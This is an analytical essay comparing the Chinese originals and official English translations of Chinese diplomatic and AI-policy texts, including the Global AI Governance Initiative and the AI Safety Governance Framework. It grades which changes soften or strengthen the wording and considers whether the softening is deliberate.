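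Her article does not give the number of differences in the test. The two percentages fit 36 and 37 out of 38, or 72 and 74 out of 76, but only 76 also fits the 91% and 70% in her main results. So the test probably covered several dozen substantive differences, of which the tools missed a few.

Together, the two tools missed only one substantive difference. The English version of a 2019 policy paper describes China as "a country that suffered abuse and humiliation in the past", where the Chinese uses the word 大国. Mokry translates this as "great power", but it literally means "big country", and a tool that chooses the mildest reading hides the claim to great-power status. Cai and Yang recommended leaving this claim out of texts for foreigners.

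These results are encouraging, but they measure only how often the tools found differences that Mokry had already identified. They don't show how often a tool raises a false alarm by mistranslating a sentence that the official version got right, and a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't tell a false alarm from a real difference. The test also wouldn't reveal differences that both Mokry and the tools missed.

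Newer AI models can align two long texts and explain each mismatch, which makes the routine work much faster. But the official English of Chinese slogans is all over the internet, so a model that has learned from it may reproduce the approved phrase and hide the difference the reader is looking for. Asking for a word-by-word gloss should reduce this risk, though such glosses can also mislead. The Economist article gives the example of Xi's 杀手锏 (*shashou jian*), which literally means "assassin's mace" but in ordinary use means little more than "trump card".

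The Loop's *Lost in translation* objects more broadly that neither AI tools nor large numbers of Mandarin speakers can replace context and judgement. That is fair for the grading and for any conclusion about motives, but finding a missing clause takes much less expertise.

### "Never right": the Rubio dispute

Official translations became a political issue in January 2025. At his confirmation hearing as secretary of state, Marco Rubio advised people who wanted to understand Xi to read the original Chinese because the official English "is never right", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The Star's *War of the words* (2025) returned to the remark at the end of May.

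Soon after the hearing, Rubio's first call with Foreign Minister Wang Yi seemed to prove him right. Wang told him 希望你好自为之, a phrase that, according to Newsday, a teacher or boss typically uses to warn a student or employee to behave. *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025), the official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, translates the sentence as "I hope you will act accordingly".

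Other translations differ. Radio Free Asia's *Rubio holds phone call with China's Wang Yi* (2025) and Reuters both have "conduct yourself well". The Chinese-language Global Times, a state newspaper, collected several versions, including Newsweek's "take good care of yourself", which it thought got the tone wrong. It also acknowledged that the Chinese phrase has an obvious note of warning. The ministry had previously translated the phrase as "make the right choice" and "be very prudent about what they say or do". This time its translator, with no single approved equivalent to follow, chose a version that barely sounds like a warning.

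Mair showed the Chinese sentence to a dozen highly educated bilingual native speakers, and none of them came close to the ministry's version. He concluded that such differences are intentional and that readers should never believe an official translation. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the speakers also disagreed with one another. Their answers ranged from "behave yourself" to a neutral "It's up to you now". They also apparently saw the sentence on its own, but "accordingly" depends on the sentence before it, in which Wang says that big countries should act in a manner befitting their status.

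The next morning, the state-run People's Daily app showed Chinese readers the difference by printing the Chinese and English accounts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs paragraph by paragraph, under a headline about how to translate the idiom. Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, told the Associated Press that the vagueness was deliberate because it allowed a veiled warning while keeping the courtesy that diplomacy needs. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* reports that Rubio denied feeling warned and accused Beijing of "playing games" with the tone of its public account. Rubio's account is possible, since neither written version is a transcript and he may have heard something else from an interpreter.

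Rubio's advice to read the Chinese is sound, and Mokry's is similar. But Rubio's "never right" goes too far, because nearly half of the 91 documents Mokry studied had no differences in the passages she compared. According to MultiLingual, she considers the translations "carefully crafted" and thinks they left China's core policy objectives intact. The article's figure for documents with discrepancies, also nearly half, covers only those with the more serious differences.

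The ministry's account of the call is short enough to check in full. Most of the English closely matches the Chinese, but the table shows three places where the English is softer and one where only the wording differs. The glosses and grades come from a direct reading of the two texts.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 要求美方务必慎重处理 | demanded that the US side be sure to handle it prudently | urged the U.S. side to handle it prudently | Degree |
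| 不能背信弃义 | cannot break faith and abandon what is right | should not renege on them | Degree |
| 大国要有大国的样子 | big countries should look like big countries | big countries should act in a manner befitting their status | Minor |
| 希望你好自为之 | I hope you will conduct yourself well | I hope you will act accordingly | Degree |

The grade in the last row is debatable. If the warning is part of the idiom's meaning, and not just its tone, the English omits it and the difference is substantive.

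The first two rows are both about Taiwan. The Chinese wording in effect implies that Washington would be committing a betrayal if it abandoned its promises on the one-China policy, while the English reads more like a reminder about a contract. A diplomat would probably learn more from the Taiwan paragraph than from the idiom that made the headlines, because the paragraph concerns a specific commitment and the idiom concerns one man's behaviour.

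## What changes in the English Global AI Governance Initiative?

The English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative omits one clause of the Chinese and changes the meaning or force of thirteen other phrases. The rest is a close translation, and every sentence in one version has a counterpart in the other.

The table compares the Chinese and English files from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, using Mokry's grades. The glosses, the assigned grades and all the counts that follow come from a direct reading of the two files. "Softer" means that the English contains a weaker accusation, request or promise than the Chinese.

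| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English | Grade | English is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 难以预知的各种风险 | various risks that are hard to foresee | unpredictable risks | Degree | Stronger |
| 攸关全人类命运 | bears on the fate of all humankind | bears on the future of humanity | Degree | Softer |
| 我们重申，各国应 | we reiterate that all countries should | We call on all countries to | Substantive | Neither |
| 我们倡议 | we propose | we would like to suggest | Degree | Softer |
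| 保障社会安全 | safeguard the safety or security of society | ensuring social security | Substantive | Neither |
| 接受他国法律管辖 | accept other countries' legal jurisdiction | (omitted) | Substantive | Softer |
| 利用人工智能技术优势 | use technological superiority in AI | using AI technologies | Substantive | Softer |
| 应坚持"智能向善" | should adhere to "AI for good" | must adhere to the principle of developing AI for good | Degree | Stronger |
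| 遵守适用的国际法 | comply with applicable international law | respect the relevant international laws | Degree | Softer |
| 都有平等发展和利用人工智能的权利 | all have the right to develop and use AI on equal terms | should have equal rights to develop and use AI | Degree | Softer |
| 鼓励全球共同推动 | encourage the whole world to promote together | We call for global collaboration to foster | Degree | Stronger |
| 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development | obstruct other countries from developing AI | Degree | Softer |
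| 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain | disrupting the global AI supply chain | Degree | Softer |
| 积极支持在联合国框架下讨论 | actively support discussing within the UN framework | We support discussions within the United Nations framework | Degree | Softer |

Four of the differences are in substance and ten are in degree. The English is softer in nine of these fourteen cases, stronger in three, and neither in two. About twenty other differences are minor, though the count depends on whether a repeated change is counted once or every time. For example, "individual citizens" become "individuals", "development barriers" become "barriers", and "dialogue" becomes "exchange".

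Nine of the twelve changes soften the text, but that is weaker evidence of a pattern than it looks. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least nine would soften the text about 7% of the time.

The count also depends on whether "softer" refers to tone or scope. In three of the nine softer cases, the English drops an accusatory word ("superiority" once and "maliciously" twice). This makes the tone milder but widens the scope of what is opposed to include obstruction without malice and manipulation by countries with no lead in AI. Counting by scope instead of tone would give six softer changes and six stronger ones.

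### Which changes could a translator have avoided?

An unofficial translation can be used as a rough check on whether translating into English required these changes. The law professor Larry Catá Backer posted the Chinese text on a blog with what he called a "crude" English translation (Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]*). It follows the Chinese almost word for word, and its English is stiff enough that it could be lightly edited machine output. Whoever or whatever produced it had no obvious diplomatic reason to soften the text.

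In three of the fourteen cases, this translation makes the same change as the official one. Both use "unpredictable risks" and "social security", and both drop "superiority". These three changes are therefore weak evidence of the ministry's intentions.

The other eleven changes were avoidable. Backer uses "We reiterate", "fate", "maliciously" and "Actively support", and translates the jurisdiction clause in full. Eight of the eleven changes make the official English softer and two make it stronger. They were not necessarily political, because a professional translator is supposed to produce something more readable than a crude draft, which often means dropping a few adverbs.

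### The missing jurisdiction clause

The only complete clause missing from the English is 接受他国法律管辖, the duty to accept other countries' legal jurisdiction. The translator could have cut it as repetition, as Cai and Yang advise, since the Chinese sentence uses 他国 ("other countries") four times and obeying a country's laws sounds much like accepting its legal jurisdiction. But the translator seldom cut repetition elsewhere in the Initiative. The English keeps "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in full, and it mentions other states' sovereignty twice within the same point.

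Another possible explanation for the missing last clause is grammatical. The Chinese sentence has no subject, so its duties fall on whoever supplies the product, usually a company. The English begins "We should respect other countries' national sovereignty", so keeping the clause would have meant writing that "we" should accept other countries' jurisdiction. In a Chinese government document, that could read as a promise by the state to submit to foreign courts, although states are generally immune from one another's courts. A careful editor might well have removed the clause to avoid that reading. Writing "suppliers should" would also have avoided it without losing anything, but it would have broken the pattern of the other points, which all start with "We".

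A wish to make China look good is a poor explanation for the omission, because the clause would reassure a government worried about Chinese AI products that their suppliers accept its jurisdiction. In most of the substantive differences that Mokry found, the Chinese version signalled more conflict with international norms than the English. Here the Chinese version instead contains an additional promise to respect other countries' legal authority.

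A wish to avoid being held to the promise is more plausible. Foreign regulators work mostly from the English, and one in a dispute with a Chinese AI company could have quoted the clause. But the Chinese text is public, and the CAC printed it directly above the English, so anyone could still translate and quote it. An editor's caution about "we" or a simple cut seems more likely than concealment, but neither file contains conclusive evidence.

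### Accusations against other states

The English version translates all four uses of 反对 in the Chinese text as "oppose". Three of these passages concern conduct associated with states, such as interfering in other countries' affairs or restricting their access to technology, and each loses an accusatory word in English. The fourth passage, which opposes the theft and misuse of personal data, is translated without any such omission.

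The English text twice omits the word 恶意 ("maliciously"). In the Chinese, it comes directly before 阻挠 ("obstruct") and 阻断 ("cut off"), so it applies to obstructing other countries' AI and cutting off the supply chain, but not to forming exclusive groups or building barriers. The English text uses "malicious" only in the point about terrorists and criminal gangs, where "malicious use" translates 恶用.

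Deliberate softening of tone explains both omissions better than ordinary editing does. The translator kept most of the other adverbs in the Initiative, including "strictly", "gradually" and "always", so there was no general habit of cutting them. The ministry's English version of the 2022 statement about American wars that Bell examined also omitted "wantonly". In both documents, the missing adverb attributes a bad motive to another state. Ordinary editing is still possible, because "maliciously obstruct" sounds shrill in English and 恶意 is more routine in Chinese. Withholding wages on purpose, for instance, is commonly called 恶意欠薪, "malicious wage arrears".

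The change affects the argument as well as the tone. A government that restricts AI chip exports on security grounds can answer the Chinese text by denying malice. That answer doesn't work against the English text, which covers obstruction whatever the motive. This difference was probably unintended, and the Chinese drafters probably meant 恶意 as a description of the restrictions, not as a legal test.

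The English version also slightly softens 阻断 ("cutting off" supply chains) to "disrupting," since a disruption can be partial or temporary.

The loss of 优势 ("superiority" or "advantage") changes the meaning substantively but is less clearly political. The Chinese text opposes using a technological lead in AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries. That points to the countries with the most advanced AI, above all the United States, although China also has a lead over most of the world. The English text opposes any use of AI for these purposes, so it applies equally to states without a lead. But the word could have been lost without political intent, since "using AI technological superiority to manipulate public opinion" is clumsy and the crude translation on Backer's blog also omits the word.

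The English wording is softer, but a reader who follows the news would still know that it refers to the United States. On the day of the launch, the state-run Global Times said in English that American restrictions were "aimed at preserving its hegemony". The official English text also keeps its opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", the second of which is a standard Chinese complaint about sanctions.

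### Support for a United Nations body

The last point of the Initiative supports discussions at the United Nations (UN) on setting up an international institution to govern AI. In the English version, 积极支持 ("actively support") becomes just "support".

The Chinese text uses 积极 ("active" or "actively") four times. The English keeps it in three places: "actively support" the role of AI in sustainable development, "active involvement" by stakeholders, and "actively develop" technologies for governance. The translator dropped it only where it described China's support for a new international institution. The omission looks suspicious because the first point translates the same phrase, 积极支持, as "actively support".

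However, 积极支持 is a set phrase in Chinese official prose, and 积极 often adds little to it. The English also omits 不断 ("continuously") all three times it occurs, in passages about making AI safer, making it easier to explain, and narrowing gaps between countries. The translator evidently dropped the adverb because it seemed unnecessary.

The 18 October summary by the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs already omits "actively" before "support discussions within the United Nations framework" and "maliciously" where it opposes exclusive groups that "obstruct" other countries. Both changes therefore date from the day of Xi's announcement or earlier, so they were not made in response to foreign governments' reactions to the text.

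Omitting "actively" weakens the English version's support, but the word "discussions" matters more. Both versions support only discussing an institution, which is a weaker commitment than supporting the institution itself.

### International law and equal rights

The third point asks AI developers to 遵守适用的国际法, "comply with applicable international law". The official English version has "respect the relevant international laws", which is vaguer. Applicable law binds the party in question, while relevant law may only concern the same subject. "Respect" can also mean taking a rule seriously without always following it.

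The translator used "strictly abide by" for 严格遵守 in the previous point, and so knew a firmer equivalent for 遵守. An English-speaking official could conclude that China takes other countries' domestic law more seriously than international law. The only basis for this in the Chinese is the word 严格 ("strictly").

But the phrase looks more like loose drafting than a legal manoeuvre. Treaties such as the Geneva Conventions use "respect" for binding duties. Lawyers also write "international law" in the singular, so the plural "laws" suggests that no international lawyer reviewed the sentence. The English version of the July 2024 Shanghai Declaration translates the same Chinese phrase as "observing applicable international law", so the vaguer wording did not become the standard translation.

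In the Chinese text, all countries *have* the right to develop and use AI on equal terms, whatever their size, strength or social system, but in the English they *should have* equal rights. The English wording expresses a hope, whereas the Chinese treats the right as something that exists and that export controls can violate.

This softening works against China's interest. A government that objects to controls on AI chips would want to claim an existing right, and the English wording supports that claim less well. The translator was probably repeating the "should" of the surrounding sentences. Strategy is unlikely to explain every softer phrase, since this one weakens one of China's own main arguments.

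### "Suggest", "must" and other verbs

The translation of other verbs suggests that the translator paid limited attention to force. The Chinese introduces the eleven points with 我们倡议, "we propose". 倡议, also the word translated as "Initiative" in the title, is a fairly confident verb used for launching a cause and inviting others to join. The English has the polite "we would like to suggest the following". Two points later, the English has "We must adhere to the principle of developing AI for good", the only "must" in the document. The Chinese there has the ordinary 应, "should", which the translator renders as "should" in the other points where it appears.

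The sentence that uses "must" also contains "respect the relevant international laws". The English therefore strengthens the verb that introduces the duties but weakens one of the duties. Someone adjusting the text for political effect would be unlikely to do both in the same sentence.

The English is also stronger where it "calls for" the world to develop AI together, share knowledge and release technology as open source, which the Chinese only encourages. The tenth point changes in roughly the opposite direction, with "support" for using AI against AI risks becoming "encourage". The translator seems to have treated such verbs as interchangeable, rather than choosing a stronger one out of enthusiasm for open-source AI.

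The translator treats 推动, literally "push forward", just as freely, rendering its four occurrences as "contribute to", "foster", "promote" and "encourage". Mokry counted the loss of this verb from the English version of a party congress report as a difference in degree. Here the translator always kept some version of it. Slogans such as "a community with a shared future for mankind" appear in their approved form, but the rule of fixed equivalents evidently didn't extend to common verbs.

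### "We reiterate"

The third introductory paragraph begins with 我们重申 ("we reiterate") in Chinese and "We call on all countries" in English, so an existing position in the Chinese becomes a new appeal in the English. Countries are supposed to do the same things in both versions, so the difference matters little. It is substantive under a strict reading of the definition, but another reader could reasonably call it minor.

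Xi had already taken this position eight weeks before the launch, at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in Johannesburg on 23 August 2023. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2023), he called for more information exchange and technological cooperation on AI. He also wanted the members to fend off risks jointly and develop governance frameworks and standards with broad consensus. The aim was to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", and the Initiative uses the same four adjectives in the same order.

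Xi addressed that speech to the BRICS members, whereas the Initiative is meant for the whole world. "We reiterate" would puzzle readers outside the group who had never heard the first statement. "We call on" suits the wider readership and sounds more natural at the start of an appeal, so ordinary editing is enough to explain the change. But the change also removes a clue to the paragraph's origin, so someone tracing how China's position developed would find the link to Johannesburg more easily in the Chinese.

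The official English versions of the BRICS passage also differ from each other. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) quotes the speech on another page with an additional aim, to "help establish an international mechanism with wide participation".

### Who is "we"?

The most frequent change is that the English adds "we" as a subject. Chinese sentences can omit the subject, and most of the duties in the Initiative are written without one. The Chinese text uses 我们 ("we") three times, all in the introduction, while the English uses "we" 26 times, 22 of them in the eleven points.

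The Chinese also has fewer words of obligation than the English. 应 or 应该 ("should") appears five times in the first four points and never in the other seven, which consist mostly of bare verb phrases such as "gradually establish and improve laws" or "put ethics first". Chinese policy documents normally set out a programme this way, and readers understand it as a list of things to be done. English needs a subject and usually a modal verb, so adding "We should" is natural and, by itself, makes only a minor difference.

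The English "we" is ambiguous. In "We support discussions within the United Nations framework", it means the Chinese government. In "We should work together to prevent risks", it means everybody, and the Chinese names "all countries" as the subject. In "We should gradually establish and improve relevant laws", it could mean either, so a reader may take the sentence as a commitment by China to pass AI laws at home. The Chinese can also be read that way, but its wording doesn't suggest it.

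The English does not add "we" to the duty to help developing countries. For 开展面向发展中国家的国际合作与援助, "carry out international cooperation with and assistance to developing countries", it has "Efforts should be made", although the sentences before and after begin with "We". This impersonal wording is closer to the subjectless Chinese than "we should" would have been, and it stands out because the translator added "we" in 22 other places. The difference is minor, though a suspicious reader might conclude that the translator avoided committing China to pay.

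### Words with misleading equivalents

The English version translates 全人类命运, "the fate of all humankind", as "the future of humanity". "Fate" suggests that survival may be at stake, as people worried about catastrophic risks from AI would put it, while "future" could refer to almost anything. The Chinese is therefore a slightly stronger statement for readers looking for Chinese views on extreme risks.

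House style is enough to explain the choice of "future". The approved translation of 命运共同体 already turns "common destiny" into "shared future". In the bilingual Global Security Initiative Concept Paper of February 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also translated 人类的前途命运 as "the future of humanity". The parallel is not exact, because that phrase includes 前途, which means "future" or "prospects". But a translator with these precedents would choose "future" without thinking about AI risk.

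The same paragraph also has a change in the other direction. It translates 难以预知 ("hard to foresee") as "unpredictable", which is a little stronger, because something hard to foresee may still be foreseeable with effort. The spokesperson's summary, another official English text from the same ministry and the same week, uses "hard-to-predict", which is more accurate. Since "unpredictable" plays the danger up in the sentence just before "future", it is harder to argue that the translator wrote "future" to play the danger down.

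The English version misleadingly translates 社会安全 as "social security", which makes welfare a precondition for AI development. This is a substantive difference for anyone who takes the English at face value. There is no sign of a motive. The translation would be a poor way to hide a concern with public order, since the next point openly opposes using AI to interfere with other countries' "social order".

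A smaller slip occurs in the introduction, where the Chinese asks for governing mechanisms that are 有效 ("effective") and the English has "efficient". A regulator can be efficient, working quickly and at low cost, without achieving its purpose. The fifth point translates the same Chinese word as "effective", so the translator knew the right equivalent and the difference is almost certainly an accident.

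### What the English keeps

The English version keeps the statements that matter most to foreign readers concerned with AI risk. Both versions call on developers to ensure that AI *always* remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). Both also call on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, although the English omits that they should do so "continuously". Both call for trustworthy AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for a system to test and assess AI by level of risk.

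The English version also keeps the political content. 以意识形态划线, literally "drawing lines by ideology", becomes "drawing ideological lines". "Exclusive groups" and "technological monopolies" are equally literal. Foreign governments would recognize these phrases as criticism of American alliances and export controls, so a ministry that wanted an uncontroversial English text would have softened them first.

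In the point on military AI, the English version keeps the special responsibility of 大国 ("major countries"), a group that includes China, to be prudent and responsible. According to Mokry, the translator of a 2019 policy paper avoided the same word when it described China, but here it is used to assign a duty rather than to claim rank.

The points on privacy, discrimination and ethics have only minor differences, none of which are among the fourteen in the table. The table also has none from the fifth and tenth points, on risk testing and technology for governance. All but one of the differences in the eleven points are in the first four, which deal with the purposes of AI and relations between states. The exception is the UN body in the last point. Softening would produce this pattern, because the sensitive material is in the first four points. Ordinary editing would too, because the later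 points are lists of technical measures that leave a translator little to rephrase.

### Do other official copies use the same English?

The official copies compared here all have the same wording, with the same clause missing. The CAC's WeChat account published the Chinese and English together. Xi'an Jiaotong University's copy of that post is dated 19 October 2023, a day before the foreign ministry's English page, which is timestamped 15:14 on 20 October. A Shanghai government website's copy of the Chinese is timestamped 15:12 the same day.

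The early bilingual post makes it less likely that different drafts explain the missing jurisdiction clause, because the CAC had both the finished Chinese text and the English when it published them. The translator could still have worked from an earlier draft without the clause, but then the CAC, the foreign ministry and later offices all either missed the omission or chose not to correct it.

A punctuation error helps show how the English text spread. In the introduction, the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a misplaced Chinese comma between "frameworks" and "norms", and the Sydney consulate's copy has a similar one. The CAC's bilingual text has a normal English comma there, as does the commerce ministry's copy, which credits the CAC's website. The English probably circulated in two slightly different files, with offices copying whichever they had without editing the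 words.

Two years later, China (2025) submitted the Initiative in both languages in a single file for a November 2025 meeting of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The Chinese text has the jurisdiction clause, but the English still lacks it, and the Chinese comma is still in the wrong place. Because nobody had corrected the comma, the repeated omission is weak evidence that somebody reconsidered the clause and again decided to leave it out.

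The choice of language at the UN had consequences. The ambassador's letter that carried the Initiative to the General Assembly in 2023 is marked "Original: English", but China does not always file in English. A letter about Taiwan from the same mission a month earlier is marked as having a Chinese original (United Nations, *Lettre datée du 26 septembre 2023, adressée au Secrétaire général*, 2023, in French).

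The UN library's record of Zhang's letter lists it in all six official UN languages. The Arabic version, Zhang's *رسالة مؤرخة 23 تشرين الأول/أكتوبر 2023 موجهة إلى الأمين العام* (2023), also lists English as the original language. It has the same omission after the duty to obey other countries' laws, so the omission reached readers who never saw the English.

The Arabic translator rendered "social security" more accurately. The UN text uses الأمن الاجتماعي, literally "social security" in the sense of safety, rather than الضمان الاجتماعي, the usual Arabic term for the welfare system. A translator could infer from the context that the sentence wasn't about pensions, but couldn't infer a clause missing from the English.

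## What changes in the English AI Safety Governance Framework?

The English translation of the AI Safety Governance Framework is more literal and more careless than the Initiative's. Version 1.0 keeps the kind of blunt political phrases that the foreign ministry softened, and most of its faults look like unfinished editing. The main exception is in the opening principles, where the English puts less weight on innovation than the Chinese appears to.

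This section makes two comparisons, both based on a direct reading of the texts. The first matches the thirty headings in the Chinese and English contents lists of version 3.0. The second compares the Chinese text of 3.0 with the English text of 1.0 and with passages from the English text of 2.0 quoted by other writers. Differences between versions can come from redrafting as well as translation, so the table includes only phrases whose surrounding text matches closely enough to suggest that TC260 left the Chinese largely unchanged.

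| Chinese of 3.0 | Literal meaning | English of 1.0 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 第一要务 | first task | Prioritize | Degree |
| 出发点和落脚点 | starting point and end point | starting point and ultimate goal | Degree |
| 个别国家利用 | individual countries use | certain countries may use | Degree |
| 恶意阻断 | maliciously cut off | maliciously disrupt | Degree |
| 出口管制 | export controls | export restrictions | Minor |
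| 培育……生态 | foster an ecosystem | Foster a safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent AI | Minor |
| 可解释性不足 | insufficient explainability | Risks of explainability | Minor |

None of the seven differences is substantive, whereas the much shorter Initiative has four that are. But the table can't show clauses that the translator of 1.0 left out, because a clause missing from the English version of 1.0 could be new in the Chinese version of 3.0.

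### Why "Safety"?

In the contents list of 3.0, 21 Chinese headings contain 安全, and the English version uses "safety" in all of them. This must be deliberate. It is an odd choice for a cybersecurity committee, because much of the Framework is about attacks. The Chinese version of 3.0 lists 17 risks inherent in the technology, and seven of those entries mention attackers, malicious acts or backdoors. All four entries on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) mention hijacking, theft or malicious interference. An English-speaking specialist would call most of these security risks.

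"Safety" suits the remaining entries better, which include models that generate false information, biased algorithms, robots that injure people and models that do not shut down when instructed. Foreign researchers also use "safety" for the debate about advanced AI, so the title places the Framework in that debate, as TC260 may have intended.

But translators with no stake in China's image make the same choice. CSET, the Georgetown centre, translated a national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The full Chinese title contains 安全 twice. CSET translates the first as "security", in "Cybersecurity Technology", and the second as "safety", in "Basic Safety Requirements", the same split as on the Framework's cover. Translators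 probably use "safety" simply because it is the natural word for an AI system that might do harm.

State media now use "safety", as TC260's English title does. They had called version 1.0 a "security governance framework". A year later, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) used "AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0", although it still links to the old "security" headline. China Daily's article on version 3.0, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), uses "safety" throughout.

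That article may even overuse "safety". It is an edited translation of a state television interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng. The Chinese text is in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. The article translates the interviewer's 供应链安全管理 as management of "supply chain safety", which suggests warehouse accidents, while TC260's English uses "supply chain security".

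China Daily also omits the interviewer's remark that 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Its editor's note names "the Chinese government" as the issuer, while the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the committee. A reader of only the English article would think the document more authoritative than it is and miss one of its firmer parts.

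### Where the English has "security"

The English version of Framework 1.0 consistently uses "security" in a few fixed phrases: "national security", "data security" and "supply chain security". Elsewhere, the choice between "safety" and "security" is hard to predict.

The English version does not consistently use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, as English specialists do. TC260 lists stolen model parameters and poisoned training data under "AI's inherent safety risks", but describes a medical or driving system that makes a wrong decision because of a hallucination as posing "security threats to users' personal safety". The list of risks uses "security" for computing infrastructure, but under the matching countermeasure, operators should run computing platforms "safely". One passage requires a "security protection mechanism" and another a "safety protection capacity", which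 probably translate the same Chinese term, 安全防护.

The translator seems to have chosen between "safety" and "security" by using the usual wording for each phrase, without a general rule. Only the paragraph on emergency response comes close to the specialist distinction. It refers to "AI safety hazards, AI security threats", which fits the distinction because hazards can arise without anyone being at fault, whereas threats usually come from someone.

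Where neither "safety" nor "security" was obviously right, the translator often used both. Apart from the heading of section 2.1, "safety and security" occurs ten times in the body and closing table of 1.0, mostly about tests and incidents. The usage is inconsistent. In the measure on training specialists, the translator wrote "AI safety talents" in the body but "talent in AI safety and security" in the closing table. A foreign university planning a joint course could reasonably ask whether the training includes cybersecurity. The Chinese presumably has one word in both places, so its readers would not have to ask.

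The phrase "social security", which misled readers of the Initiative, also appears in Framework 1.0, in a heading about "traditional economic and social security risks". It is less likely to suggest pensions there because it comes after "economic", and the entry below the heading uses the clearer "socioeconomic security". Since the same awkward phrase appears in a text from a different institution, a political motive for it in the Initiative is even less likely.

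### Innovation as the "first task"

The principles at the start of the Framework rank its aims. In the Chinese text of 3.0, they form one long sentence. It gives equal weight to development and safety, then makes promoting AI innovation and development the 第一要务, or "first task", and preventing safety risks the 出发点和落脚点, the point where the work starts and ends. 第一要务 is a strong expression that the party has long used for economic development, as the first task in governing the country.

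In the English version of 1.0, the corresponding lines are "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" and one that makes preventing risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". "Prioritize" is weaker than the "first" in the Chinese, since a government can prioritize several things at once. "Ultimate goal" is slightly stronger than the Chinese, because it sounds like the purpose that everything else serves. An English reader could easily conclude that safety matters more than development. The Chinese leaves more room to conclude that development matters more, and Sheehan and Singer find that China weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

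This depends on the Chinese text of 1.0 also containing 第一要务. It very probably did, because the other phrases in the English principles match the Chinese text of 3.0 almost one for one and in the same order. They even include "whole-process, all-element governance chain", which no translator would have written without a Chinese phrase to translate.

Either a desire to reassure foreigners or translators' habits would explain both changes. "Starting point and ultimate goal" is a common translation of the second phrase, and many translators would shorten "take as the first task" to "prioritize" if they wanted a short line. The layout also encourages short verbs, because the English version of 1.0 splits the principles into eleven short bullet points, nearly all of which start with a verb. The list gives "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" the same prominence as ten other aims.

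One roughly translated bullet in TC260's English text of version 1.0 is missing a noun. It asks for safe and transparent "AI for the technical research, development, and application". The Chinese text of 3.0 calls for fostering an ecosystem (生态) for research and application. China Daily's 2024 report on version 1.0 also used the word "ecosystem", so the Chinese text of 1.0 must have contained it too, and the official translator dropped it.

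The first principle is also softer in the English of 1.0 than in the Chinese of 3.0. The Chinese has 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the bottom line on safety", and a bottom line in Chinese political language is a limit that nobody may cross. The English has "We make every effort to ensure AI safety", a promise only to try. But the Chinese of 3.0 also calls for regulatory sandboxes and room for error, which the English of 1.0 lacks, so TC260 probably revised the whole principle, and the firmer phrase may be new.

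In both editions, the English heading of that principle is "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". The Chinese heading, 包容审慎、确保安全, puts two phrases side by side, "inclusive and prudent" and "ensure safety". The translator joined them with "to", which makes tolerance of new technology a means of achieving safety. The Chinese text under the heading treats them as separate demands, to give innovators room for error and to act promptly against serious risks.

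### Ideology and "illegal information"

The English text of Version 1.0 keeps the Framework's political risks, which suggests that the translation was not meant to make it look purely technical. TC260 warns that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", a term that most foreign governments would avoid in a technical guide. The text also has a separate entry on "cognitive warfare", in which social media bots gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power". Few English readers would understand "discourse power" without help, since it is a word-for-word translation of 话语权, roughly the ability to make others listen and to set the terms of debate.

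The English version of 1.0 also keeps Marxist vocabulary, with its prediction that AI will bring "tremendous changes in production tools and relations". Cai and Yang, the China Keywords translators, replaced similar language with livelier English, but TC260's translator evidently did not try to do the same.

The entry on cognitive warfare also borrows from the Initiative, whose Chinese text opposes interference in other countries' 内政、社会制度及社会秩序 ("internal affairs, social systems and social order"). In the Framework's English, AI can "interfere in internal affairs of other countries, social systems, and social order". Here "of other countries" modifies only "internal affairs", so the other two items seem to refer to social systems and social order in general. The difference is minor, and the word order is enough to explain it.

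A harder problem is that a correct translation can still mislead. In its section on inherent risks, the Chinese text of 3.0 warns twice that a model may output 违法信息, "illegal information", and 1.0 has "illegal" in similar places. A European reader will think of fraud or child abuse, but in China the category also includes political speech. Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of the country's binding AI rules. The English text doesn't supply the legal background that a Chinese reader already has.

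"Alignment" also differs in meaning between the two languages. According to the Chinese text of version 3.0, training data with false or biased content can affect a model's 价值观对齐 ("alignment of values") and even lead it to output illegal information. In English-language research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Here it also covers keeping the model's output within Chinese content law. A translator would have to write "value alignment", a term foreign readers would recognize, so they would probably miss the difference.

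### Other countries and the United Nations

The Chinese version of Framework 3.0 accuses 个别国家 ("individual countries") of using technological monopoly and export controls to create barriers and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. This is the Framework's only accusation against other states, and the only one of the 17 inherent risks that it blames on governments.

In the English version of 1.0, "certain countries may use unilateral coercive measures", and these countries "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". The foreign ministry's translator had dropped 恶意 ("maliciously") from the same charge in the Initiative eleven months earlier, but TC260's translator kept it. Party-state institutions therefore had no general rule against accusing other countries of malice in English. The ministry or one translator decided to omit the word from the Initiative, perhaps because diplomats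 care more about tone than standards experts do.

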